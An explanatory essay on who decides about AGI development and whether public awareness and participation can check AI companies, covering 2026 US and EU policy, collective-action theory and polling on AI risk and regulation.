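# Citizens and the governance of AGI: public opinion, participation, and the case for mass awareness as a check on tech elites

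## Who makes decisions about AGI and what citizens can do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A small number of companies are trying to build it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In surveys, most people say they want slower development and tighter rules. As of late 2026, company boards make some of the decisions about AGI and governments make others, while a few of the most important have no public procedure. Citizens can try to influence any of these decisions through elections, local votes, protest and some newer methods. Some campaigners expect citizens to go further, through a "collective awakening" in which many people come to understand what the companies are building, see that others object too, and act together to overrule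 them.

### What the terms mean

There is no agreed test for AGI. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) uses a stricter definition than the one above: a non-biological system that can perform any cognitive function people now perform, at least as well as the median person. OpenAI's definition, which the paper quotes, is looser: "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." A system that drafts contracts and writes software better than most professionals, but cannot learn an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does, might count as AGI under one definition but not another.

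Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, but US federal agencies now use the term more broadly. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered them to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. The statutory definition, given in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, including a program that suggests films. A federal notice about "Super Intelligence" is therefore usually about ordinary software.

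Legislators mostly avoid both words and set thresholds for computation instead. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets a similar threshold at 10^25. These thresholds are crude, since a better method can produce a more capable model from less computation, but officials can check them. They also mean that no legislature is likely to hold a single vote on whether to have AGI, because authorities consider one model or one building at a time.

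### The decisions at stake

Four kinds of decision about AGI come up repeatedly. In the first, a company decides whether to train a more capable model, which means committing a great deal of money and computing power to a system whose abilities nobody fully knows in advance. The second is when to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. The third is where to build the data centers, which house the chips needed to train and run it. The fourth is who bears liability, meaning who pays when a system causes harm. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful about the other three decisions.

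Lazar and Pascal think this division leaves out the main question, which is whether people want AGI built at all. They argue that public debate has focused on guardrails instead, and they point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. Their complaint about procedure is fair whether or not AGI should be built. No American institution is responsible for deciding that, so the companies' separate training decisions in effect settle the question in favor of building it.

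### The companies

The companies have the most freedom in decisions about training. No American law requires them to ask permission before training a more capable model. In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems, and that no agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong (thezvi reprints the statement in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). Six months later the states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

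Lazar and Pascal say that a few people at very few companies make the decisions about AGI, and they call this self-evidently undemocratic. It isn't self-evident, because democracies leave many consequential decisions to private firms, and a legislature that could intervene but doesn't has arguably given a sort of consent. Their argument about boards is harder to answer. Some AI companies have adopted unusual structures meant to serve the public as well as investors, but a board still cannot represent the societies its decisions affect, and once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, their interests tend to determine the company's priorities. Lazar and Pascal cite the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within five days.

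Not all the companies defend this position. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the decisions about AI safety and called for mandatory testing before release. The Decoder, in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, says the safety concern is probably genuine but that compulsory reviews would favor large, well-funded firms over cheaper competitors. The companies' promises about their own conduct are not yet binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the White House accord six of them signed in September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, is voluntary.

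### The federal government

Release used to be the companies' decision too. In 2026 the executive branch took a share of it, without any new statute from Congress.

On June 2 the president signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers may submit models for evaluation. If officials designate a model a "covered frontier model", its developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly set 90 days, and the order contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The order also states that it does not authorize any mandatory license.

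Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the workarounds were simple and that other public models had similar ones. Because the controls barred use by any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, the company switched both models off for every customer. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Fable came back on July 1, after Anthropic added new safeguards. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small preview at the government's request, although it had wanted an open launch. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process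 should not become the long-term default.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing regime. The Center is an advocacy organization critical of the administration, and it acknowledges that its more alarming scenarios, such as one political party getting early access to a model before an election, are hypothetical. The events themselves are well documented, since the companies and the Commerce Secretary announced most of them. It is unclear whether officials have a standing procedure or improvised one. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but had not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so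 the two pieces are not independent sources. Citizens who dislike the arrangement therefore have no published text to object to. They can hold the president accountable at the polls, but elections are a very imprecise way to control a decision about one model in one month.

Congress could replace all this with a statute but so far has not. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January they can investigate without Republican support, using hearings, document requests and subpoenas to force companies and officials to disclose information (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). They will still need Republican votes to legislate, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber,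 or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes.

### The states and preemption

State legislatures have done more. California, Colorado, Texas and Utah are among the states with rules for AI across the private sector, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The Texas law, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when people are dealing with an AI, and bans the development of AI that encourages suicide or crime. California comes closest to regulating AGI by requiring developers to file information on any catastrophic risks from their models, as Roll Call notes in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). This requirement does not give the state power to refuse a training run.

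How long such laws last depends on preemption, the principle that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress required companies to report a serious AI incident within ten days, "floor" preemption would let a state keep a stricter three-day deadline but not a looser thirty-day one. If Congress also made the federal rule a ceiling, it would override the three-day deadline too. Much of the industry's interest in a national law depends on which version Congress writes.

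As of the end of November 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). None of these is a statute, so the state laws stand unless a court strikes one down or Congress acts.

States and their local governments also hold most of the power over data centers, through zoning, permits and electricity regulation. The White House's March 2026 proposals would have Congress stop states from regulating AI development but leave local authorities to decide where data centers go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). They would also stop states from penalizing developers when a third party breaks the law with their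 product. These are only recommendations. For now, courts decide who pays for harm under ordinary law, and the sums can be large. In September 2025 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright suit against Anthropic. Federal agencies also have some older tools. The Federal Trade Commission already applies consumer protection law to companies' claims about their AI, and the terms of government contracts often spread into the wider market, according to the National Law Review in May 2026.

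### Europe and other governments

The European Union is the main Western authority with a general AI law in force. Under the AI Act, companies that offer models trained with the most computation in the EU must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, wherever the models were built. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and call on it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act regulates the release of models more than their training, since a company in California needs no European permit to begin a training run.

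China requires a security assessment and registration for public chatbots that could sway opinion. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests models before release with the companies' agreement. Most other governments can decide which services operate in their territory and whether anyone may build a data center there, but they control little beyond it. American companies therefore decide whether to train the next American model, and most of the world's people can neither choose those companies' directors nor vote in the United States.

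### What citizens can do

Local ballot measures are the most direct route to a binding result, because a measure that passes can bind the local authority. American voters passed more than 40 measures restricting data centers in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But these measures regulate only buildings, and a company that loses in one county can look for another.

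Voters in state and national elections influence decisions about AGI indirectly, by choosing the people who write statutes, appoint regulators and, in the president's case, control the export powers that took Anthropic's models offline. Between elections, citizens can press those people by contacting their representatives. A member of Congress who hears from constituents about AI every week has a reason to sponsor a bill or question an executive at a hearing.

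Protests are not binding, but they can draw attention to decisions that officials or executives would rather make unobserved, and they can show scattered objectors that others agree with them. Boycotts work by reducing revenue, so their force depends on how much a company needs the customers who leave. Employees have a different kind of leverage because companies cannot train models without them. They can refuse work, resign, or tell the public what they have seen. During the OpenAI crisis, staff used this leverage to restore a chief executive. Nearly all of them threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and he did.

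Citizens' assemblies bring together residents chosen by lottery to hear evidence and make recommendations. Those recommendations affect decisions only if a government or company has committed to act on them. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, observing that whoever invites the input still controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome.

### From awareness to a decision

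Having an opinion on AI is not enough to make someone use these routes. Whether they do also depends on the issue's salience, which is how much weight they give it when they vote or act. Two voters may both tell a pollster that the companies should slow down, but if one picks her candidate on that issue and the other picks his on the price of groceries, a politician who sides with the companies loses only the first vote.

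Public concern therefore has to go through several steps before it becomes a rule that a company must obey. People have to become aware of what the companies are building, form an opinion about it, and care enough for the issue to compete with others such as rent and health care. They then have to organize, because a legislator cannot negotiate with a million people who worry separately. Somebody has to draft the measure, gather the signatures and try again after the first defeat. Finally, someone with the power to enforce a decision has to make it. These steps do not always happen in this order. Organizers also create awareness, and a single accident could make the issue much more salient within a week. Not every binding decision comes about this way, either. Officials imposed the export controls of June 2026, the strictest limit that any American authority had yet put on an AI release,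 after a report from Amazon.

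## The argument that an aware public can overrule the AI companies

The phrase "collective awakening" covers a family of arguments that appeal to both right and left. *Tech elites warn reality itself may not survive the AI revolution*, a conservative article in The Blaze, uses the phrase itself, calling for "a collective awakening and urgent debate" before "unelected technocrats" decide what happens to people whose jobs disappear. *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), written by left-wing activists for The Progressive, argues that the companies' need for land, permits and electricity gives the public a way to control them.

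### Who makes the argument

Tristan Harris, who made his name criticizing social media, gives one of the fullest versions of this argument in his TED talk *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025). He argues that developers race because each believes a rival will build the technology anyway, and that everyone else lets them because the outcome seems inevitable. He calls this belief in inevitability self-fulfilling because people who hold it stop looking for alternatives. His remedy is common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Once it is common knowledge that everyone finds the present course unacceptable, he says, the rational choice is to coordinate on a different one.

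Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin turn this into a political program in Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. Raskin pictures a balance scale with trillions of dollars of investment on one side, and says only a "human movement" could outweigh it. Harris wants politicians' phones to ring until AI is near the top of their priorities. They count both employees who threaten to resign over mass surveillance and an airline passenger who puts down his phone to smile at a baby as part of the movement, which is so broad that it would be hard to tell whether it is growing.

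In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in" (statement printed in full in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). According to the preamble, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures object. In Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". In his summary of the essay, he says that people can set limits on AI through their governments, as they have on nuclear technology and the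 bioengineering of humans.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson provide a historical basis for the argument. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023), which Chesterman (2026) reviews in *Silicon Sovereigns*, disputes the assumption that machines that raise productivity also raise wages. They argue that the gains from industrialization spread because workers and citizens organized, challenged elites' choices about technology, and forced a fairer division. Acemoglu also signed the superintelligence statement. He and Johnson put less weight on awareness than Harris does, and more on countervailing power, meaning organized groups, such as unions or voters, that can force a powerful firm to bargain.

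### The argument as six premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case in order. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A few people at a few companies decide how AGI will develop.
2. Most people would refuse the present course if someone asked them.
3. They do not act on that view because they do not know the stakes, or do not know that others agree.
4. Awareness raises the salience of AI, so that more people vote and act on it.
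5. When salience is high enough, public opinion beats the companies' money.
6. There is still time for this to happen before the important decisions are final.

The first two premises are about why the companies should answer to the public, and the other four are about how the public could make them. Many political scientists would probably accept the first two and doubt the others. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 26%. That is too low an estimate for the argument, because a law could pass even if some premises were false, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the weakest premise.

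### Whether people would refuse

Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes Harris saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". The number is rhetorical, since investors and governments also constrain the companies, but very few people do decide on training runs. The journalist Garrison Lovely goes further in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), writing of the project to build AGI: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance."

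The first half of that sentence is true. Lovely's example is an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped revise the "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. Anthropic decided whether to use the results, and it asked people how they would adjust the system but not whether it should exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he has consistently called for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. In September 2026 he told CBS that some joint oversight by elected governments might be the right direction, though it would take years. Lovely points out that Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, powerful AI could arrive before the oversight begins.

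The second half is a guess about how people would vote in a referendum that has never been held. Surveys find majorities for slower development and stricter rules, but before a referendum the companies would spend heavily on advertisements about cancer drugs and competition with China, which could change how people vote. Lazar and Pascal object as strongly as Lovely to how the companies decide, but they accept that a democratic public might choose to build AGI. In that case, they would want a well-funded public research program alongside the private ones. The campaigners' case doesn't depend on Lovely's claim. It requires only that most people would set conditions that the companies do not now meet, which is also all that the superintelligence statement assumes.

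### Why people who object might still do nothing

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the classic explanation of why large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest. Suppose a safety rule would cost one AI company $2 billion and would be worth $50 to each of 100 million adults. The public would gain $5 billion in total, far more than the company would lose. But when deciding whether to campaign, the company has $2 billion at stake, while each adult has only $50.

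| | The company | One citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the rule | $2 billion | $50 |
| Possible action | A $20 million lobbying campaign | An hour spent writing to a representative |
| Effect on the rule's chances | Lowers them by 5 percentage points | Raises them by one in a million |
| Expected benefit of acting | $100 million | One two-hundredth of a cent |

The company makes a good investment, but the citizen wastes an hour. She also gets her $50 if other people write the letters, so she has a reason to leave it to them. Economists call this free riding. AI companies can also free ride on each other's lobbying, but there are few of them, and one large company may gain enough from a campaign to pay for it alone.

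The problem remains even when the stakes are larger. If the rule would also reduce the citizen's own risk of death, and she valued that at $100,000, her letter would be worth ten cents to her. So she can understand the danger perfectly, as Harris hopes, and still have no selfish reason to act. Concern for others can give her a reason. The letter is worth $5,000 to the public as a whole, so if she values a stranger's dollar at a hundredth of her own, it is worth about $50 to her. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made this argument about voting in 2007, and it helps explain why mass movements exist.

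Olson thought large groups needed "selective incentives", benefits that go only to members, such as a union's legal help. Wealthy donors can also pay an organization's costs so that its supporters don't have to, as in the Future of Life Institute's multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which began in February 2026. This funding avoids the free-rider problem but makes the campaign depend on its donors as well as on the public.

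Harris's point about common knowledge concerns a different obstacle. Suppose two engineers at an AI company both object to its plans, and each will sign an open letter if the other will. A friend tells each of them, separately and in confidence, that the other objects. The first engineer still can't tell whether the second knows about her objection, so she can't be sure he will sign, and she holds back. If the friend instead tells them both over lunch, they sign, even though they have learned nothing new about AI, because each now knows that the other knows. The political scientist Michael Chwe built *Rational Ritual* (2001) around this logic, which explains why a signed public statement can get people to act together when a private conviction, however common, cannot.

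People do misjudge each other's opinions. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American estimated around 40%. Surveys could test whether the same gap exists for AI. If people already believe that everyone dislikes the AI companies, telling them so will not change much.

Even when people are waiting for each other to act, small accidents can decide whether they do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to walk out of an AI company. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must already have left before he or she will join them. The thresholds run from zero to 99, with one employee at each number. The employee with a threshold of zero leaves first, which is enough for the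 employee with a threshold of one. Once those two are out, the employee with a threshold of two follows, and this continues until all 100 have left.

Now suppose that the employee with a threshold of one has just taken out a mortgage, and will leave only if two others have gone first. The first employee walks out, but nobody is now willing to be second, so the protest ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A staff survey would find the same opinions in both cases, although one leads to a mass walkout and the other to a single departure. Polls therefore cannot show whether a protest is about to spread, and campaigners may do better to find one more willing early joiner than to make everyone slightly more worried.

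Olson's and Granovetter's theories make opposite predictions about how people respond when they learn that others plan to act. Granovetter's model predicts that more people will join, while Olson's predicts that some will free ride by staying home. Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang tested this before a 2016 march in Hong Kong by telling a random group of university students how many fellow students planned to attend. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), they report that students who had underestimated this number became less likely to go after learning it. This was one march in one city, so it does not refute Granovetter's model. But campaigners cannot assume that common knowledge will help them, and they may need to persuade people that their own presence still matters.

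### Whether attention beats money

The companies have much more money than their critics, so the argument depends on public attention making up for the difference. E. E. Schattschneider gave a reason to think it can in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He compared politics to a street fight with a crowd watching. The spectators far outnumber the fighters, so the result depends on whether they join in and which side they take. The side that is losing in private therefore wants to draw in the crowd, while the winning side wants to keep the fight private. An AI company with a sympathetic contact in an agency gains nothing from a televised hearing, but its opponents might.

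Schattschneider also warned that a conflict changes as more people join it, because newcomers bring their own disputes. For example, people who join a fight over superintelligence because of their electricity bills may settle for lower bills.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) provides evidence from another field, the regulation of hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. In the countries Culpepper studied (France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands), voters rarely followed the subject, and organized managers usually got the rules they wanted. He called this "quiet politics" and attributed the managers' influence mainly to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise, and less to campaign donations. Both advantages weaken when voters are watching, because a politician who defers to business on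 a prominent issue may lose votes at the next election.

AI policy has plenty of room for quiet politics, because the companies understand their models better than most legislators do. But Culpepper concludes only that business loses some of its advantage when salience is high, which does not show that the public can overrule it. Public attention also fades, often before officials have written the detailed rules. And in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that technology platforms have a defense that other businesses lack, because their customers rely on them and dislike regulation that threatens the service. Many people who tell pollsters they distrust AI also use a chatbot at work, and they might object if a new law made it worse.

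The best-known test of who gets their way in American politics is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans about a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of about 40 powerful interest groups and industries, and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

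On its own, middle-income opinion predicted outcomes fairly well. But when Gilens and Page put all three influences into one statistical model, the coefficient for middle-income opinion fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. A coefficient of 1 would mean that going from the least support to the most took a proposal from certain failure to certain adoption. The system also favored the status quo. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

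Critics replied that the model cannot easily separate the influence of two groups who mostly want the same things. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that it can greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on about nine in ten of the 1,779 questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns (2015) argued that the two groups tend to rank policies similarly, so a government that follows the affluent often ends up close to what the middle wants. Gilens answered that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too do not have influence of their own.

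The critics have a good case that headlines calling the United States an oligarchy went too far. But the dispute over income is only partly relevant to AI. Household income at the 90th percentile was about $146,000 in 2012, which is more typical of a successful professional than of an AI company's owner. The interest-group result applies more closely to the companies, and the critics mainly dispute the results on income. Gilens and Page did not compare salient issues with obscure ones, so they did not test whether public attention can overcome the influence of money. But pollsters tend to ask about issues that people have heard of, and organized groups still had a large effect on those.

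This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's emphasis on countervailing power. Chesterman writes that "users have interest but no leverage; tech companies have leverage but no interest" in limiting themselves. In the late nineteenth century, journalists and unions helped build the movement that restrained the railway and oil magnates, but he thinks both institutions are now much weaker. His modern example of success is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which a union sought limits on the use of AI. The writers had the public's attention, but they could also stop work. An aware public without comparable leverage over the companies may be unhappy about AI but unable to restrain them.

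### AI populism

Public anger about AI has already produced a politics that the awakening argument only partly predicts. Jasmine Sun, in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), defines AI populism as a view of AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI onto an unwilling public to cut jobs and watch people. They care little whether a chatbot is useful or a self-driving car is safer, because they object to who is imposing the change.

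Harris expects people to act because they understand what is coming, but Sun observes that people who care a lot about AI no longer tend to know a lot about it. She sees established groups attaching AI to policies they already wanted, such as a tax on billionaires, much as Schattschneider would have predicted. This may make the movement stronger, since it does not have to teach millions of people about training runs. The movement's demands also become harder to predict and may have little to do with AGI.

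Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, welcome the populist frame. They think arguments about humans versus machines have philosophical merit but move few voters, and that more voters would respond to a contest between ordinary people and a government allied with technology companies. They want organizers to take up not only data centers but also jobs, monopoly power, and the harm to journalism and education. Sun, writing just after two attacks on Sam Altman's home within four days, is more worried. She expects more conflict unless politicians offer a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears and shares out the gains, though she says she does not yet know what it would contain.

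Public pressure might also come too late. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He fears that if the government ignores public anger until then, it will respond to a crisis with hasty rules that could damage the industry without protecting people. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If both are right about the timing, the public will gain power over AI policy only after the most important decisions.

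### Objections of principle

Voters cannot judge whether a test shows that a model is safe, and most have no reason to learn how. One reply is to divide the question, as the superintelligence statement does, so that scientists judge whether superintelligence would be safe and the public judges whether it wants superintelligence at all. Knowing machine learning does not help anyone decide how large a risk of disaster is worth accepting for faster medical research. This reply works well for the broad question of whether to proceed, but less well for the details. Sun reports that her friends in the industry think local data center bans merely move construction to other countries, and she concedes that they are probably right. The public can have a sound goal and still choose a measure that does nothing to achieve it, so people with technical knowledge have to help write the rules.

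Another complaint is that the word "awakening" implies that anyone who disagrees is asleep. Harris similarly urges his audience to break others out of a "trance". A campaigner who assumes that every dissenter has not yet understood cannot discover that he is wrong. Informed people do disagree about AI. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Some may have changed their minds since, but they already knew about the technology. Other people know what the companies intend and, perhaps because they are ill, want them to hurry. Supporters of the argument can meet this objection by giving people balanced information, measuring how their opinions change, and accepting the result even if people become more enthusiastic.

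Tech elites also disagree among themselves, so the conflict is not simply between them and the public. Richard Branson and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the whole industry to leave its "default path" and to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. This disagreement helps the campaigners in some ways. On Schattschneider's logic, an executive who is losing an argument within the industry has a reason to bring in the public. Harris's account of the race also implies that some executives would welcome a rule that bound their rivals too, in which case the public would be solving the companies' coordination problem more than overpowering them. But citizens could also help one company against another and believe they had overruled them all.

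The most hostile objection is that talk of superintelligence helps the companies it seems to threaten. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe make flawed systems look all-powerful, which attracts investment and feeds the idea of a race with China. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He says that executives who warn of disaster present themselves as the only responsible guardians of the technology, and that regulators turn to hypothetical systems and neglect warehouse workers whose movements are already dictated by algorithms.

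The charge has some merit, especially when the person giving the warning is also raising money. But a warning can be useful to a company and still be true, and O'Sullivan himself allows that the work on long-term risk clarified real questions of control. His charge also fits an executive who seeks trust and capital by saying that only his company can build superintelligence safely better than it fits the Future of Life Institute, which is asking governments to prohibit it. As for distraction, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants and found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms. That result applies to readers, though, and legislators with limited hearings may still have to choose between the two subjects.

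These critics agree with Harris and Aguirre that AGI is not inevitable and that companies benefit when people think it is. A campaign can make that case without asking anyone to believe in superintelligence. Someone worried about her job or her electricity bill can oppose the same training run as someone who fears extinction, although the two may disagree once the company offers to pay for the electricity.

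## What people say they want in surveys

The awakening argument assumes that most people would reject the present course of AI development if asked. Pollsters have asked similar questions. In American polls from 2026, most people say that AI is moving too fast and that the government should regulate it more, and these results vary little between pollsters. Answers about how dangerous AI is, or whether anyone should stop it, vary much more with the wording of the question.

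### Speed and regulation

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February, with "not sure" as a possible answer. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The polls were eight months apart, and opinion may have shifted in between. But the share who said AI was moving too fast is nearly the same in both, which suggests that few people give that answer only because they can't choose "not sure".

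In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said too little and 8% too much. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said too little. In a spring survey of 1,099 adult citizens by YouGov (2026), 48% wanted much more regulation and another 27% wanted somewhat more. In May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent.

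Legislators can learn from these answers that people want the government to do more, but not how much more. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants a ban on training larger models can both say the government has done too little. People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In the Annenberg Center's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, while a third were not sure. When Fox News offered voters a longer list in December 2025, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

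People also want regulation to do more than make products safer. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people to imagine an AI tool that had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, and 81% wanted a human involved as well. Better test results alone may therefore not be enough for a company to win the public over.

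### How dangerous people think AI is

In 2026, anywhere from 17% to almost three quarters of Americans appeared to believe that AI might end humanity, depending on the question. The highest figure comes from a Quinnipiac poll (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). The lowest comes from a poll of 2,064 adults by the British firm Public First for Politico (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). Three other polls fall in between. One is by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026), another is an October poll by Reuters and Ipsos, and the third is a survey of 3,008 registered voters described in the magazine The Argument (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

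| Poll (2026) | View of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published in October | It could threaten human survival | Almost three in four |
| Politico/Public First, September | The risk that it destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | It could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% of voters |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
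| The Argument, May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of voters |
| Politico/Public First, September | It will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

One person can give most of these answers without contradicting herself. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, she would agree that AI could threaten human survival and might call the risk moderate, but she would not call extinction likely. Whether she calls the risk "high" depends on what she compares it with, since a 10% chance is low for rain but very high for a plane crash.

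Newspapers make the spread of answers harder to see. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is accurate, but that majority includes the 26% of respondents who called the risk moderate. Without them, the figure is 37%.

In the ABC poll, far more respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%) than saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. This fits Sun's description of AI populism, in which people object to AI for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

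None of the figures in the table is the true one. The low figures show that most Americans do not expect AI to kill everyone, but they might still support expensive precautions if they think it is possible, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Polls about the risk alone do not measure how much people would pay to reduce it.

### Slowing down, pausing and keeping ahead of China

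Support falls as the proposed remedy gets stronger. Over 90% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll said it was very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI, according to International Business Times. Slowing development is popular, but much less so. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 55% called a slowdown a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and about a third gave no view, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the Politico poll that same month, 48% preferred a pause to reduce risks and 31% preferred continued development. Very few people want to stop AI altogether, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18.

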